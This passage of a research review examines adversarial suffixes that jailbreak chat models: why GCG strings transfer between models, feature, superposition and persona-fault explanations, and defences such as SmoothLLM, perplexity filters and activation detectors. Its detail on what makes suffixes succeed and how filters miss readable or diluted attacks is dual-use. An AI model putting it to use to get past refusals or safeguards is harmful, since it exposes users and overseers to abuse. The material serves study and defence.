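The other intervention changed the search to favour either a larger push or a larger orthogonal shift. On Llama-3.2, the best setting for push raised the success rate from 1.38% to 2.14%, and the best setting for orthogonal shift raised it from 1.45% to 2.65%. Giving either property too much weight made the suffixes worse. The test of push used 40,000 request–suffix pairs for each setting, so the gain is unlikely to be luck. The test of orthogonal shift used only 2,000 pairs for each setting, and its gain amounts to 24 more successes.

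Ball and colleagues' results also complicate the idea that preference training protects models. Suffixes transferred between requests more easily on Qwen2.5-3B, which had preference training, than on any of the other three models, including Vicuna, which had none.

Suffixes found on Llama-3.2 worked much better on Qwen than suffixes found on Qwen did on Llama-3.2. Suffixes with a larger push were again more likely to succeed on Qwen, but too few succeeded in the other direction to analyse. Similarity between two models is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this difference alone. The strength of the suffix and the resistance of the target must also matter.

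### From transfer to shared representations

It is tempting to conclude that if a string found on one model works on another, the two must represent it in the same way. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, show mathematically that this doesn't follow. Take a network that turns an input $x$ into an internal vector $\phi(x)$ and computes its output as $w \cdot \phi(x)$. Build a second network by transforming the vectors with an invertible matrix $Q$ and adjusting the output weights to compensate:

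$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^{T}w, \qquad \tilde w \cdot \tilde\phi(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

The two networks give the same output for every input, so any attack through the input works equally well on both, even though their internal vectors may be very different. Adding a vector $\delta$ directly to the internal representation has the same effect on both only if $w \cdot Q\delta = w \cdot \delta$. If $Q$ is a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, the effect on the second network is typically about 1% of the effect on the first.

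Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern in ten image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting points. Changes to the image transferred almost fully, while changes to internal vectors mostly did not. These classifiers had no chat format, safety training or distillation in common, so shared data and design can be enough for transfer, at least for images.

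In tests on language models, *soft prompts*, which are optimised vectors that needn't correspond to any tokens, rarely transferred between independently trained models. They often transferred between 13 fine-tuned versions of one Llama model. The internal vectors of those versions were nearly parallel, with cosine similarities above 0.9, compared with under 0.05 for independently trained models. A GCG suffix is ordinary text, so it can transfer without such close alignment.

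Models can also be alike in a looser sense, if texts that have similar activations in one model also have similar activations in another. Rotating a model's activations doesn't affect this similarity. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, measured it in 20 open models. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 prompts with the closest activations in each model, then checked how much two models' lists overlapped. They compared this overlap with how well about 10,000 attack prompts of many kinds, including role play and translation, transferred between models.

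Some pairs of models with low similarity had strong transfer, though no pair with high similarity had weak transfer, so similarity seems to help transfer without being necessary for it. Angell and colleagues also averaged the two directions of transfer for each pair, which would hide an imbalance like the one Ball and colleagues found.

They then used distillation to change how similar the models' representations were, much as Zou and colleagues had proposed. They trained three student models, each on a teacher model's replies to harmless instructions and on refusals the student had written itself. Similarity rose in every case, with the largest rise from 0.28 to 0.42. Attacks that worked on the student, including new GCG suffixes, also transferred better to its teacher. This is good evidence that distillation can cause transfer, even when the student sees none of the teacher's replies to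 harmful requests. It is weaker evidence that similar representations are the reason, because distillation also gives the student its teacher's style and habits of reply.

Meade and colleagues describe a case in which distillation was not enough to make suffixes transfer. They trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on a set of conversations that included replies from the chat version. This student shared its teacher's original weights, tokeniser, chat template and system prompt, and refused harmful requests almost as reliably. But suffixes from the student, like those from the 20 other sources tested, transferred negligibly at best to the teacher. The student was much easier to attack than the teacher, possibly because it didn't learn by imitation the resistance that the teacher gained from preference training.

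This case also suggests that a shared chat format is not enough to explain transfer, as does the failure to transfer between the two sizes of Llama-2. A shared format is not necessary either, since suffixes found on Vicuna transferred to MPT-7B, which uses a different template. Zou and colleagues also saw transfer between models that split the same text into different tokens.

Suffixes transfer more reliably from a chat model to versions of it fine-tuned for new tasks. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) made five fine-tuned versions of each of eight models and found that GCG prompts usually transferred best from a model to its own fine-tuned versions. But prompts found on Llama-2-7B worked on only 24.4% of requests to its fine-tuned versions, compared with 47.4% for prompts optimised on those versions directly. A model and its fine-tuned versions share almost everything, including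 safety training, so these results can't show which shared feature makes the prompts transfer.

Tan and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the parent's activations to predict which prompts would transfer to a descendant. For Llama-2-7B, it was right about 75% of the time. If prompts in the classifier's test set transferred about as often as in the main experiment, always guessing "no" would be right about 76% of the time, so the classifier's accuracy would mean little.

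Suffixes can also transfer between models when refusal isn't involved. One of Yamamura and Ganguli's grade-raising suffixes also worked on Qwen and Gemini models, though larger models tended to be less affected. These suffixes contain readable praise, which any model trained on English could respond to, even if the models have little else in common. The same may be true when a suffix for harmful requests contains a phrase such as "putting Sure".

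When the target is an arbitrary output, suffixes can be so specific that they identify a model. *TRAP* (2024) describes suffixes that make one model give a chosen number when asked for a random one, while other models still answer at random. *SRAF* (2025) reports suffixes that work as fingerprints for the Llama-2 family. On eight other families, they produced the target response less than 5% of the time in nearly every test, and at most 6% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B. Models have no common tendency to produce a particular number or fingerprint. A suffix that encourages compliance, however, can exploit an existing tendency in almost any chat model, because they all comply with ordinary requests.

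## Feature, interference or fault: competing accounts of what the model responds to

Three accounts could explain what a model is responding to when a suffix changes its reply. On the *feature* account, the string contains patterns that the model has learned to associate with a kind of reply. On the *interference* account, the tokens have no such association, but their directions inside the model happen to overlap with the refusal direction. On the *fault* account, the string disrupts the model's processing, so the model portrays the Assistant badly.

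### Real patterns that people can't see

The feature account began in image recognition. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that adversarial images, which many researchers had treated as flukes, exploit patterns that predict the correct label in ordinary images. A classifier learns to use any pattern that helps it predict the label, and a faint texture may help as much as ears or a tail.

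They define a feature as any numerical property $f$ of an image $x$. It is useful if it tends to agree with the correct label $y$, which is +1 or −1. It is also *non-robust* if an attacker can reverse that agreement with a small permitted change $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big] > 0 \quad \text{but} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0$$

Suppose a texture has an average value of 0.1 in pictures of cats, labelled +1, and −0.1 in pictures of dogs, labelled −1. Multiplying the texture's value by the label gives 0.1 on average, so the texture helps identify the animal. If an attacker can shift the value by 0.3 towards the opposite label without anyone noticing, that average falls to −0.2 and the texture now indicates the wrong animal on average.

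To show that such features are useful, Ilyas and colleagues made small adversarial changes to the training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures in ten classes. They relabelled each image with the wrong class that the attack had targeted, so the whole set looked mislabelled to a person. They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary pictures, where guessing would get 10% right and normal training gets 95.3%. The network got 63.3% right when they had picked the wrong classes at random, and 43.7% when they had given every image in a class the same wrong label. In the second case, the visible shapes consistently pointed to the wrong answer, so the network must have learned from the adversarial changes.

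The feature account also explains transfer, since networks trained on similar pictures should learn similar faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled images. The designs that learned more from these images were also more vulnerable to attacks made for the original network.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how real these features are, arguing that a network should be able to learn good general representations from truly useful features alone. Ilyas and colleagues themselves accept that adversarial examples can have other causes. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial images that don't transfer and from which a new network learns nothing useful.

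Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, call such images *adversarial bugs*, meaning that they exploit blind spots of one particular set of weights. To identify them, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and checked whether an adversarial image changed the copies' outputs too. After random crops, small rotations and similar changes, the attacked network correctly classified about 86% of the images built not to fool the copies, whereas ordinary adversarial images kept their wrong label 95% of the time. Weak attacks often relied on bugs, and stronger ones mostly manipulated features. Both kinds therefore exist, at least in image classifiers, though Crawford and colleagues think they probably lie on a continuum.

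Text also has clear examples of non-robust features. Wallace and colleagues attacked an entailment model that was misled by the word "nobody" because the word had occurred mostly in contradictions. A suffix would also be a non-robust feature if its tokens had tended to accompany compliant replies in the training text. To repeat the 2019 experiment, researchers could train a new model on text in which optimised strings were the only clue to the right label, then test it on ordinary text. Duan and colleagues came fairly close when they fine-tuned models on garbled instructions, but their strings had started from the words of the readable versions.

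### Suffixes that impose a format

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Unseen*, applied the feature account to chat models. They had a model rewrite the replies to 1,000 harmless requests in a fixed format, either a poem or a point-by-point list. They searched for a single suffix that would make a model answer any request in that format. Each suffix had two versions, one made of ordinary tokens and the other of free vectors that need not match any token. They tested the suffixes on 500 other harmless requests, to see whether the format carried over, and on 520 harmful ones.

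| Suffix | Llama-2-7B: harmless replies in the format | Llama-2-7B: harmful requests that succeeded | Mistral-7B: harmless replies in the format | Mistral-7B: harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem, tokens | 88.4% | 0.0% | 77.0% | 66.8% |
| List, tokens | 87.0% | 67.8% | 88.4% | 88.3% |
| Poem, vectors | 96.4% | 3.8% | 94.4% | 89.0% |
| List, vectors | 98.4% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 98.1% |

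The list suffixes overcame refusal even though the search that produced them used no harmful requests or replies. The poem suffixes imposed their format on Llama-2 about as well, but hardly ever made it comply with harmful requests. A suffix can therefore control the form of a reply without weakening refusal.

The reply's opening words may explain the difference. A reply that begins "1. The first step" has already started to comply, and Lin and colleagues found that a stray space made Vicuna comply by getting it to start a numbered list. If the list suffix works the same way, the search that found it had much the same target as GCG's.

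Zhao and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, optimising suffixes on harmful requests paired with harmful replies and then adding them to harmless requests. One suffix made the model answer as if writing a program in BASIC, an old programming language, and another made it repeat its own phrases. Each style appeared in more than half of the replies to harmless requests, and both suffixes worked on about 90% of harmful requests.

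Both of these suffixes were vectors, but a token suffix that worked on 77.8% of harmful requests to Llama-2 also put 78.6% of harmless replies into bullet points. According to their 2024 preprint, *Adversarial Suffixes May Be Features Too!*, the researchers had noticed that GCG suffixes also sometimes produce point-by-point answers. They found the styles by looking through the replies, and they acknowledge that some suffixes produced no style they could recognise.

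They then fine-tuned several models, including some from OpenAI, on harmless conversations in which every reply had the same format. Lists, BASIC programs and repetitive replies each led the models to comply with most harmful requests. Poems and randomly chosen harmless conversations had a much smaller effect. A strong tendency to reply in a certain form, whether it comes from a suffix or from training, can thus override the tendency to refuse.

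The main objection is that the two papers use "feature" differently. For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature is a pattern in the input that predicts the right answer in natural data. Zhao and colleagues found a recognisable pattern in the output, such as replies written as lists. This reveals little about why the suffix produces that pattern, because a suffix that worked through interference or a fault could have the same effect.

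Their measurements inside Llama-2 don't remove this difficulty. They correlated the model's final-layer vector for a harmful request with a suffix against its vectors for the request alone and the suffix alone. For the BASIC suffix, the correlation was 0.17 with the request and 0.83 with the suffix. For the poem suffix in vector form, it was 0.95 with the request and 0.54 with the suffix. But the model converts this final-layer vector directly into its next word, so the figures may mostly reflect whether the reply begins with a program or a refusal.

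### Interference between overlapping directions

A language model has to represent far more concepts than its vectors have dimensions. Llama 3 8B, for example, uses vectors with 4,096 dimensions and has a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens. At most 4,096 directions can be at right angles to one another, but vastly more can be nearly so. Researchers call storing extra concepts along these nearly perpendicular directions *superposition*.

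The price is interference. Suppose an activation $h$ is a sum of concept directions $v_i$, each of length one and present with strength $a_i$. The strength that the model reads along direction $v_j$ is then

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other concepts. It stays small in ordinary text because few concepts are active at once, and the model can learn to ignore weak readings. But an attacker can choose many small contributions that all have the same sign.

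Suppose each of a suffix's 20 tokens adds 0.5 to the activation at the last template token. Each does so along a direction that has nothing to do with refusal but has a cosine of −0.1 with the refusal direction. The refusal signal changes by

$$20 \times 0.5 \times (-0.1) = -1.0$$

although no single token lowers it by more than 0.05. If the signs were random, as we might expect with a random suffix, the contributions would largely cancel and the total would typically be about 0.2 in either direction. In the earlier example, the model refused a request with a signal of 7 and complied at 4 or below. One drop of 1.0 would not be enough to make it comply, but the same drop in three layers would.

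However, a cosine of −0.1 is unlikely to arise by chance. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size, and only about 3% of pairs fall below −0.03. Twenty tokens at −0.03 would lower the signal by only 0.3. Interference could overcome a refusal only if the suffix activated its concepts more strongly, or if training had placed some unrelated concepts closer together than chance would.

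Interference of this kind should also move the activation far in directions perpendicular to the refusal direction. If the 20 directions in the example are otherwise perpendicular to one another, that movement is about 2.2, more than twice the drop in the refusal signal. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes that worked on more requests tended to cause larger perpendicular shifts, but a suffix with real content would cause them too.

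### Experiments on superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) was the first to link superposition to adversarial examples. In small networks that compress a list of numbers and then reconstruct it, vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. The researchers hesitated to say how much this mattered in practice.

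In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) studied similar toy networks, which had to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions. They found that superposition affected vulnerability to attack, and vice versa. When they made the features rarer in the data, the networks packed in more of them and generally became easier to attack. When they trained the networks to resist attacks, the networks packed in fewer features.

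They could test only the second of these effects in ResNet18, a real image classifier, because they could not set its level of superposition directly. They estimated that level with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small added network that breaks an activation down into a limited number of features. The activations of classifiers trained to resist attacks were easier to reconstruct, which suggests that these classifiers had less superposition. A strong attack also activated 2.8 times as many features in the classifier's last stage as normal images did, as expected if the attack combined many small effects.

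Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, calculated the best possible attack on a simple network. To turn class $j$ into class $k$, the attacker should change each input $i$ by an amount

$$\delta_i \propto v_i \cdot (w_k - w_j)$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction the network assigns to input $i$, and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions it uses to read off the two classes. If input $i$ were unrelated to both classes and the directions did not overlap, $\delta_i$ would be zero. Attacks found by an ordinary gradient search matched this formula with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had a dimension for every class, all 1,000 attack attempts failed.

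Features that often occur together ended up with little overlap, because interference between them would cause frequent errors. Features that rarely occur together can overlap without causing many errors. An optimised suffix mixes code, markup and several languages, so it could activate such features together.

Whether attacks transferred between Stevinson and colleagues' networks also depended on how the features were arranged. Attacks transferred to a separately trained network 5% of the time when the training data left the arrangement free, and 98% of the time when strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

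They then attacked larger image classifiers. An attack that turned a truck into a car also affected the scores for unrelated classes such as ships and horses, as the overlaps predicted. The correlation with the predicted pattern was 0.89 when ten classes shared two dimensions and 0.16 when they had ten dimensions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this test used only the overlaps in the final classification step and didn't recover features from earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary.

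The best evidence against a simple link comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. If superposition causes vulnerability, training a network to resist attacks should always reduce it. They measured the number of features that a layer effectively uses as

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total activation. Four equally active features give $F = 4$, but if one of them has a share of 97% and the others 1% each, $F$ is only about 1.2. In image classifiers, training against attacks as much as doubled $F$ on two-class tasks and cut it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Larger networks were more likely to gain features. A network can therefore become harder to attack while packing in more.

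This counts against the idea that the amount of superposition determines vulnerability, but it doesn't rule out a weaker version of the interference account, because $F$ doesn't measure which features overlap. Gorton and Lewis found that networks with the same amount of superposition could differ in vulnerability, and that vulnerability dipped when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. A suffix's effect depends on how many concepts overlap with refusal, which could be few even in a model with a lot of superposition.

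### Interference in language models

All of those attacks were on toy networks or image classifiers, and the evidence from language models is less direct. *Signal in the Noise* (2025) reports a search for unrelated features that interfere with each other in two small models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M. Features for locations interfered with features for data types in programming languages, and this pairing appeared in more than two models. For some types of feature, tokens chosen using interference in the small models also steered much larger Llama and Gemma models better than random tokens did. The interference account requires effects like these, but steering a model towards a feature is a different task from overcoming a refusal.

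Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) studied adversarial suffixes in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*. They modified six language models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, by passing their activations through a sparse autoencoder while the models ran. The autoencoder rebuilds each activation from a limited number of features, which may discard much of the small interference. They optimised GCG suffixes separately for the original and modified models, and the median success rate was 55% on the originals and 19% on the modified ones. In Gemma-2 9B, suffixes found on the original model worked on the modified one 0.9% of the time when the autoencoder kept about 11 features active and 21.2% when it kept about 310.

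These results fit the interference account, but Saiyed and colleagues didn't measure superposition, and the autoencoder also made the search harder. On a Llama model, suffixes optimised through the autoencoder for 500 steps worked on the original model 24% of the time, compared with 64% after 1,500 steps. The standard 500-step search evidently stopped well short of the best suffixes, which may explain part of the fall in success.

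They also compared the features that each suffix activated most strongly. The overlap averaged 0.36 between suffixes from different models and was 0.09 between suffixes and random text. With two lists of ten features, about five would be shared in the first case and fewer than two in the second. The feature account predicts shared features, but they would also appear if the same concepts interfered with refusal in each model.

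One finding fits poorly with the idea that a suffix's effect is the sum of many tiny contributions. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that certain critical tokens in a suffix strongly influenced refusal, with downstream effects similar to those of the model's features for harm. If a few tokens account for most of the suffix's effect, researchers can ask what those tokens are associated with in the training text, which is a question about features.

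A better test would directly change how much the features overlap. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) describes a way to fine-tune a language model on a task so that its features lie nearly at right angles, without reducing its performance on that task. The paper leaves open whether this makes the model harder to attack. Running GCG on such a model would be the experiment that Gorton and Lewis couldn't do in a real network.

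### A corrupted portrayal or a changed character

Marks and colleagues start from a general theory of chat models, the *persona selection model*. According to this theory, a model learns to simulate many kinds of character in pre-training, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the chat model behaves. For example, training a model to write insecure code can lead it to express a wish to harm people. The theory's explanation is that a person who writes insecure code is more likely to express such a wish.

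Adversarial suffixes are hard for the theory to explain, because a jumble of brackets and odd words gives no character a reason to comply. Marks and colleagues believe that the string probably exploits faults in the underlying language model. The model still portrays the Assistant but does it badly, much as a character might behave differently if the story's author were drunk. They also attribute some other strange errors to the model's limits rather than the character's traits, such as when a model that is good at mathematics states that 9.11 is larger than 9.9.

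The fault needs to last only for the first few words, because a model tends to continue a compliant opening, as the forced-opening experiments showed. Marks and colleagues report no experiment on the fault itself, and the term "fault" is too vague for anyone to know what to look for. Transfer is also hard to explain, since there is no obvious reason why separately trained models should have the same fault. Similar data may produce similar faults, as it produced similar overlaps in Stevinson and colleagues' networks.

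In a published reply to the essay, one reader asked why the portrayal had to be a bad one. The string might convince the author that the character has changed, rather than make the author drunk. The model might interpret the string as a statement that the Assistant gives in to its desire to please.

Success rates can't settle this, because the model complies in either case. Marks and colleagues describe tools that might. In 2025, Chen and others found *persona vectors*, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Adding these vectors to the activations changes the model's behaviour. In the same year, Lu and others found an *Assistant Axis*, which tracks how far a model is playing the Assistant rather than another character.

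Let $\hat t$ be a persona vector of length one, for sycophancy say, and $\hat r$ the refusal direction. The two may overlap, in which case a fall in refusal alone would look like a change in character. With a cosine of −0.3, a drop of 4 in the refusal signal would register as a rise of 1.2 in sycophancy. Researchers should therefore remove the overlap before measuring how far the suffix moves the activation:

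$$t' = \hat t - (\hat t \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r, \qquad \Delta = t' \cdot (h_{\text{with suffix}} - h_{\text{without}})$$

Researchers should take this measurement at the last template token, before the reply begins, because a model that has started to comply may infer a more compliant character from its own words.

If the suffix changes the character, the shift $\Delta$ should be large, consistent across requests, and similar to the shift caused by a readable description of an assistant that is too eager to please. The suffix should also affect harmless requests, making the model agree more often with a user's false claim. Undoing the shift should restore refusals. If the suffix only corrupts the portrayal, refusals should fall without any consistent change in the Assistant's traits, and undoing any small shift should make little difference.

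Existing results don't settle which of these accounts is right. The shifts in *From Stories to Features* towards concepts such as "secret disclosure" could describe what the model is about to do rather than the character it is playing. A suffix that makes a model give health tips as a BASIC program doesn't seem to make the Assistant more eager to please, but it does more than disrupt the model's portrayal of the Assistant, since the replies follow a recognisable style.

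### Which accounts can be true together

The feature and interference accounts are compatible as general explanations. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) combines them, arguing that training a network to resist attacks makes it abandon non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so reduces superposition. In Elimadi's experiments, the features that networks dropped had interfered with others more than those they kept. Gorton and Lewis also reinterpret the experiment with mislabelled images. They think a network can learn from adversarial changes because those changes activate interfering combinations of useful features.

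The accounts differ on why any one token in a suffix works. The token may lower the refusal signal because similar text accompanied compliance in training, or because its direction happens to overlap with the refusal direction. A suffix of 20 tokens could easily contain tokens of both kinds.

Interference could also be the fault that Marks and colleagues have in mind, since they don't specify the fault and unrelated concepts leaking into the refusal signal would qualify. The feature account is harder to reconcile with theirs. If the training text linked a string's patterns with compliance, a model that complies is applying what it learned, and nothing has gone wrong in its processing.

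Three experiments could help distinguish between the explanations for a particular suffix. The last column covers only faults of a single set of weights, like the bugs Crawford and colleagues describe.

| Experiment | Learned feature | Interference | Fault of one set of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try the suffix on copies of the model trained from other random starting points | Still works | Works if the copies have the same overlaps | Fails |
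| Train copies without the text that links its tokens to compliance | Fails | Works if the copies have the same overlaps | Fails |
| Fine-tune the model so that its features overlap less | Still works | Works less often | Hard to predict |

A suffix could both corrupt the model's portrayal of the Assistant and change the character it portrays, but at different moments. A fault could first make the model write "Sure", and the model could then treat that opening as evidence that the Assistant is a character who complies.

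## How fragile the strings are and how they are detected

Small edits that would hardly affect ordinary text often stop an optimised string from working. Cherepanova and Zou tested this on gibberish prompts that made Vicuna and Llama-2 produce a chosen sentence. They removed, replaced or reordered tokens at random, trying each change five times. Removing or replacing one of the 20 tokens broke more than 70% of the prompts, and changing two or more broke over 90%. Reordering broke slightly fewer prompts, but moving four tokens still broke more than 95%.

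These results suggest that most of the tokens in such a prompt matter, rather than just a few trigger words. A failure rate above 70% when one of the 20 tokens is replaced at random means that at least 14 of them matter on average. If only five mattered, the prompt would break at most a quarter of the time. Rakotonirina and colleagues shortened 73% of their optimised prompts, but this is consistent with most tokens mattering, because they searched for tokens that each prompt could lose. A prompt with a single dispensable token would pass their test and still stop working after most random deletions.

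Removing all the punctuation broke 97% of the prompts. This is weak evidence that punctuation has a special role, because removing it usually deletes several tokens at once, and deleting any two tokens breaks most prompts. The test was also strict, since the model had to reproduce its target sentence word for word.

### Random edits as a defence

Suffixes for harmful requests are fragile too. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that changing a tenth of a GCG suffix's characters could bring its success rate below 1%. The defence they built on this makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and has the model reply to all of them. It then takes a majority vote on whether the replies are harmful and returns one that agrees with the majority.

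Suppose each altered copy has a probability $\alpha$ of not producing a harmful reply. With $N$ copies, the defence succeeds with probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\, \alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.8, a single copy stops the attack 80% of the time and a vote among 11 copies stops it 98.8% of the time. Robey and colleagues calculate $\alpha$ by assuming that a suffix fails exactly when at least $k$ of its characters change. Real suffixes are unlikely to have such a sharp limit, so the formula is a guide to how the defence works but doesn't guarantee its success rate.

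Without the defence, GCG succeeded on about 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% to Llama-2. When the defence used more than six copies and replaced characters at random, both rates fell below 1%. Even with two copies, they fell to 13.9% and 3.1%. The defence required extra computation and made answers to ordinary questions somewhat worse. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, for example, Llama-2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed.

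Changing a small share of a prompt's characters can damage a much larger share of the suffix's tokens. The Llama-2 prompts averaged 168 characters, including 95 in the suffix. Changing a tenth of the prompt's characters alters 16, about nine of them in the suffix. If the suffix has the usual 20 tokens, nine scattered changes damage seven or eight of them, and the tokeniser may split the damaged words into very different pieces.

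Jain and colleagues changed a prompt's tokens without changing its text by splitting some words into smaller pieces. This reduced GCG's success rate on Vicuna-7B from 79% to 52%. Some suffixes therefore depend on their exact tokens, but many still worked, perhaps because the method leaves some of the suffix's tokens unchanged. Splitting words also raised the success rate of harmful requests without a suffix from 6% to 11%, which fits the finding by Geh and colleagues that unusual tokens can weaken refusals.

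Jain and colleagues also had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before it went to Vicuna. The attack's success rate fell from 79% to 5%, the same as with no suffix, because ChatGPT usually rewrote the request and left out the gibberish. If the suffix had contained a message that ChatGPT could decode, the paraphrase might have kept some of it. But ChatGPT could also have decoded an instruction such as "begin with Sure" and dropped it as irrelevant to the paraphrase.

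### Why readable instructions survive

Ordinary language is redundant. "Pleese sumarise this artcle" is still clear because the remaining letters and the surrounding words help identify each word. Models also learn from text with many spelling mistakes. A readable jailbreak, such as a long role-play scenario, spreads its persuasive content over many sentences, so no small edit removes it.

SmoothLLM was therefore less reliable against PAIR, which uses one language model to write readable attacks on another. It cut PAIR's success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5 but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested SmoothLLM on six open models with 100 readable jailbreaks, collected mostly from public sources. The average success rate was 13.3% without SmoothLLM and 15.2% with it.

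Pratap and colleagues think the added noise sometimes makes a model less safe, since the attack success rate on Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from 24% to 38%. Their test of a perplexity filter makes this doubtful. The filter flagged none of the prompts, so it can't have protected any model, yet Phi-4's rate in that test was 11%. Differences of this size can evidently arise even when a defence has no effect. The average is still good evidence that random edits do little against readable attacks.

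A typical optimised string works only when entered almost exactly. If these strings were a language, we would expect more redundancy, since a speaker can usually reword a sentence or drop a word without losing the message. Universal suffixes work after hundreds of different requests, but they too tolerate few changes to themselves.

A fragile string can still carry information. A compressed file is full of information, and one wrong byte can ruin it. In Cherepanova and Zou's experiment, twenty tokens have to specify a whole sentence, which leaves little room for redundancy. GCG also scores only the exact string it is testing, so it doesn't favor strings that would still work after a typo. The fragility may therefore come from the search, as the unreadability does.

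The strings seem fragile partly because the test is strict, but Melamed and colleagues also found that replacing tokens disrupted garbled prompts more than their readable counterparts. However, other models could answer new questions about the content of the strings that Duan and colleagues optimised for translation, which would not be possible if the strings worked only as passwords. How much a string resembles language seems to depend on what the search rewarded.

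Fragility alone also can't show whether a suffix works through a few strong tokens or many weak ones, because a suffix made of many weak tokens can be either fragile or robust. In the earlier example, a model refused a request with a signal of 7 and complied at 4 or below. If each of 20 tokens lowers the signal by 0.15, the signal just reaches 4, and removing any token restores the refusal. If each lowers it by 0.2, the suffix still works after losing five tokens.

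### Filtering by perplexity

A second kind of defence looks for the gibberish instead of damaging it. A perplexity filter runs the prompt through a language model, averages how unexpected each token is, and flags the prompt if the result exceeds a threshold. The scoring model can be much smaller than the one it protects. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) used GPT-2 to score about 1,400 prompts with GCG suffixes. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, and all those whose suffix had actually been optimised were above 200.

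A perplexity filter easily catches raw GCG output because the search does nothing to make the text probable. Cherepanova and Zou found that their optimised prompts were about as improbable to Llama-2 as random tokens. Each token was slightly easier to predict from the one before than in a random string, so the prompts had some structure, but it didn't show in their overall perplexity. The filter detects unusual text, whether or not that text affects the model.

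Averaging over the whole prompt can hide a short burst of gibberish. Suppose a 20-token suffix has a perplexity of 3,160, as in the example near the start, and the rest of the prompt has a perplexity of 40. The whole prompt's perplexity is about 360 if the rest is also 20 tokens long, but about 50, which looks ordinary, if the rest is 400 tokens long. Jain and colleagues therefore also tried a filter that scores ten tokens at a time and flags the prompt if any group is too improbable. Both this filter and the whole-prompt version caught essentially all the GCG prompts.

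*Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* goes further and looks for adversarial text token by token.

Detecting attacks by their high perplexity also causes false alarms. Alon and Kamfonas scored about 175,000 harmless prompts, and some had a perplexity ten times higher than the attacks. High scores were common for short prompts containing code, mathematics, misspellings, odd symbols or languages other than English. One typo can sharply raise the perplexity of a short text. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports a GPT-2 perplexity of 137 for "This film is good" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". Changing "good" to "bad", which reverses the meaning, raises it only to 237.

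Text in a language that is rare in the scoring model's training data will look improbable even when it is perfectly written, so speakers of that language would get the most false alarms. Programmers face a similar problem. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025) reports that, in tests with 18 models, some programming languages were clearly harder to predict than others, so a threshold that suits one could be too strict for another.

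Even a modest rate of false alarms matters when attacks are rare. In Jain and colleagues' tests, the ten-token filter flagged about 9% of ordinary instructions. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, the filter would flag about 900 harmless prompts for every attack. Jain and colleagues consider 9% too many to reject outright and suggest giving flagged prompts further checks.

Alon and Kamfonas reduced false positives by considering prompt length as well as perplexity. Many harmless prompts with very high perplexity contain only a few words, whereas a GCG prompt includes a full request and a long suffix. A classifier using both measures caught 355 of 359 suffix attacks in their test data, but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks, since those read like ordinary text.

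Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text but poorly against a readable one. It also warns of false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics. In *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026), a filter set to flag 1% of real users' prompts missed a third of the attacks found by a search that favoured natural text.

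### Detection from activations

A detector can also examine how a prompt affects the model's activations. Harmless gibberish and a working suffix may be equally improbable, but only the suffix should disturb the refusal signal. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, studied one such detector, JBShield, in Llama-3-8B. JBShield looks for two directions in the activations, one associated with harmful requests and the other with jailbreaks, and flags a prompt only if both are strong enough. It caught 98% of ordinary GCG prompts.

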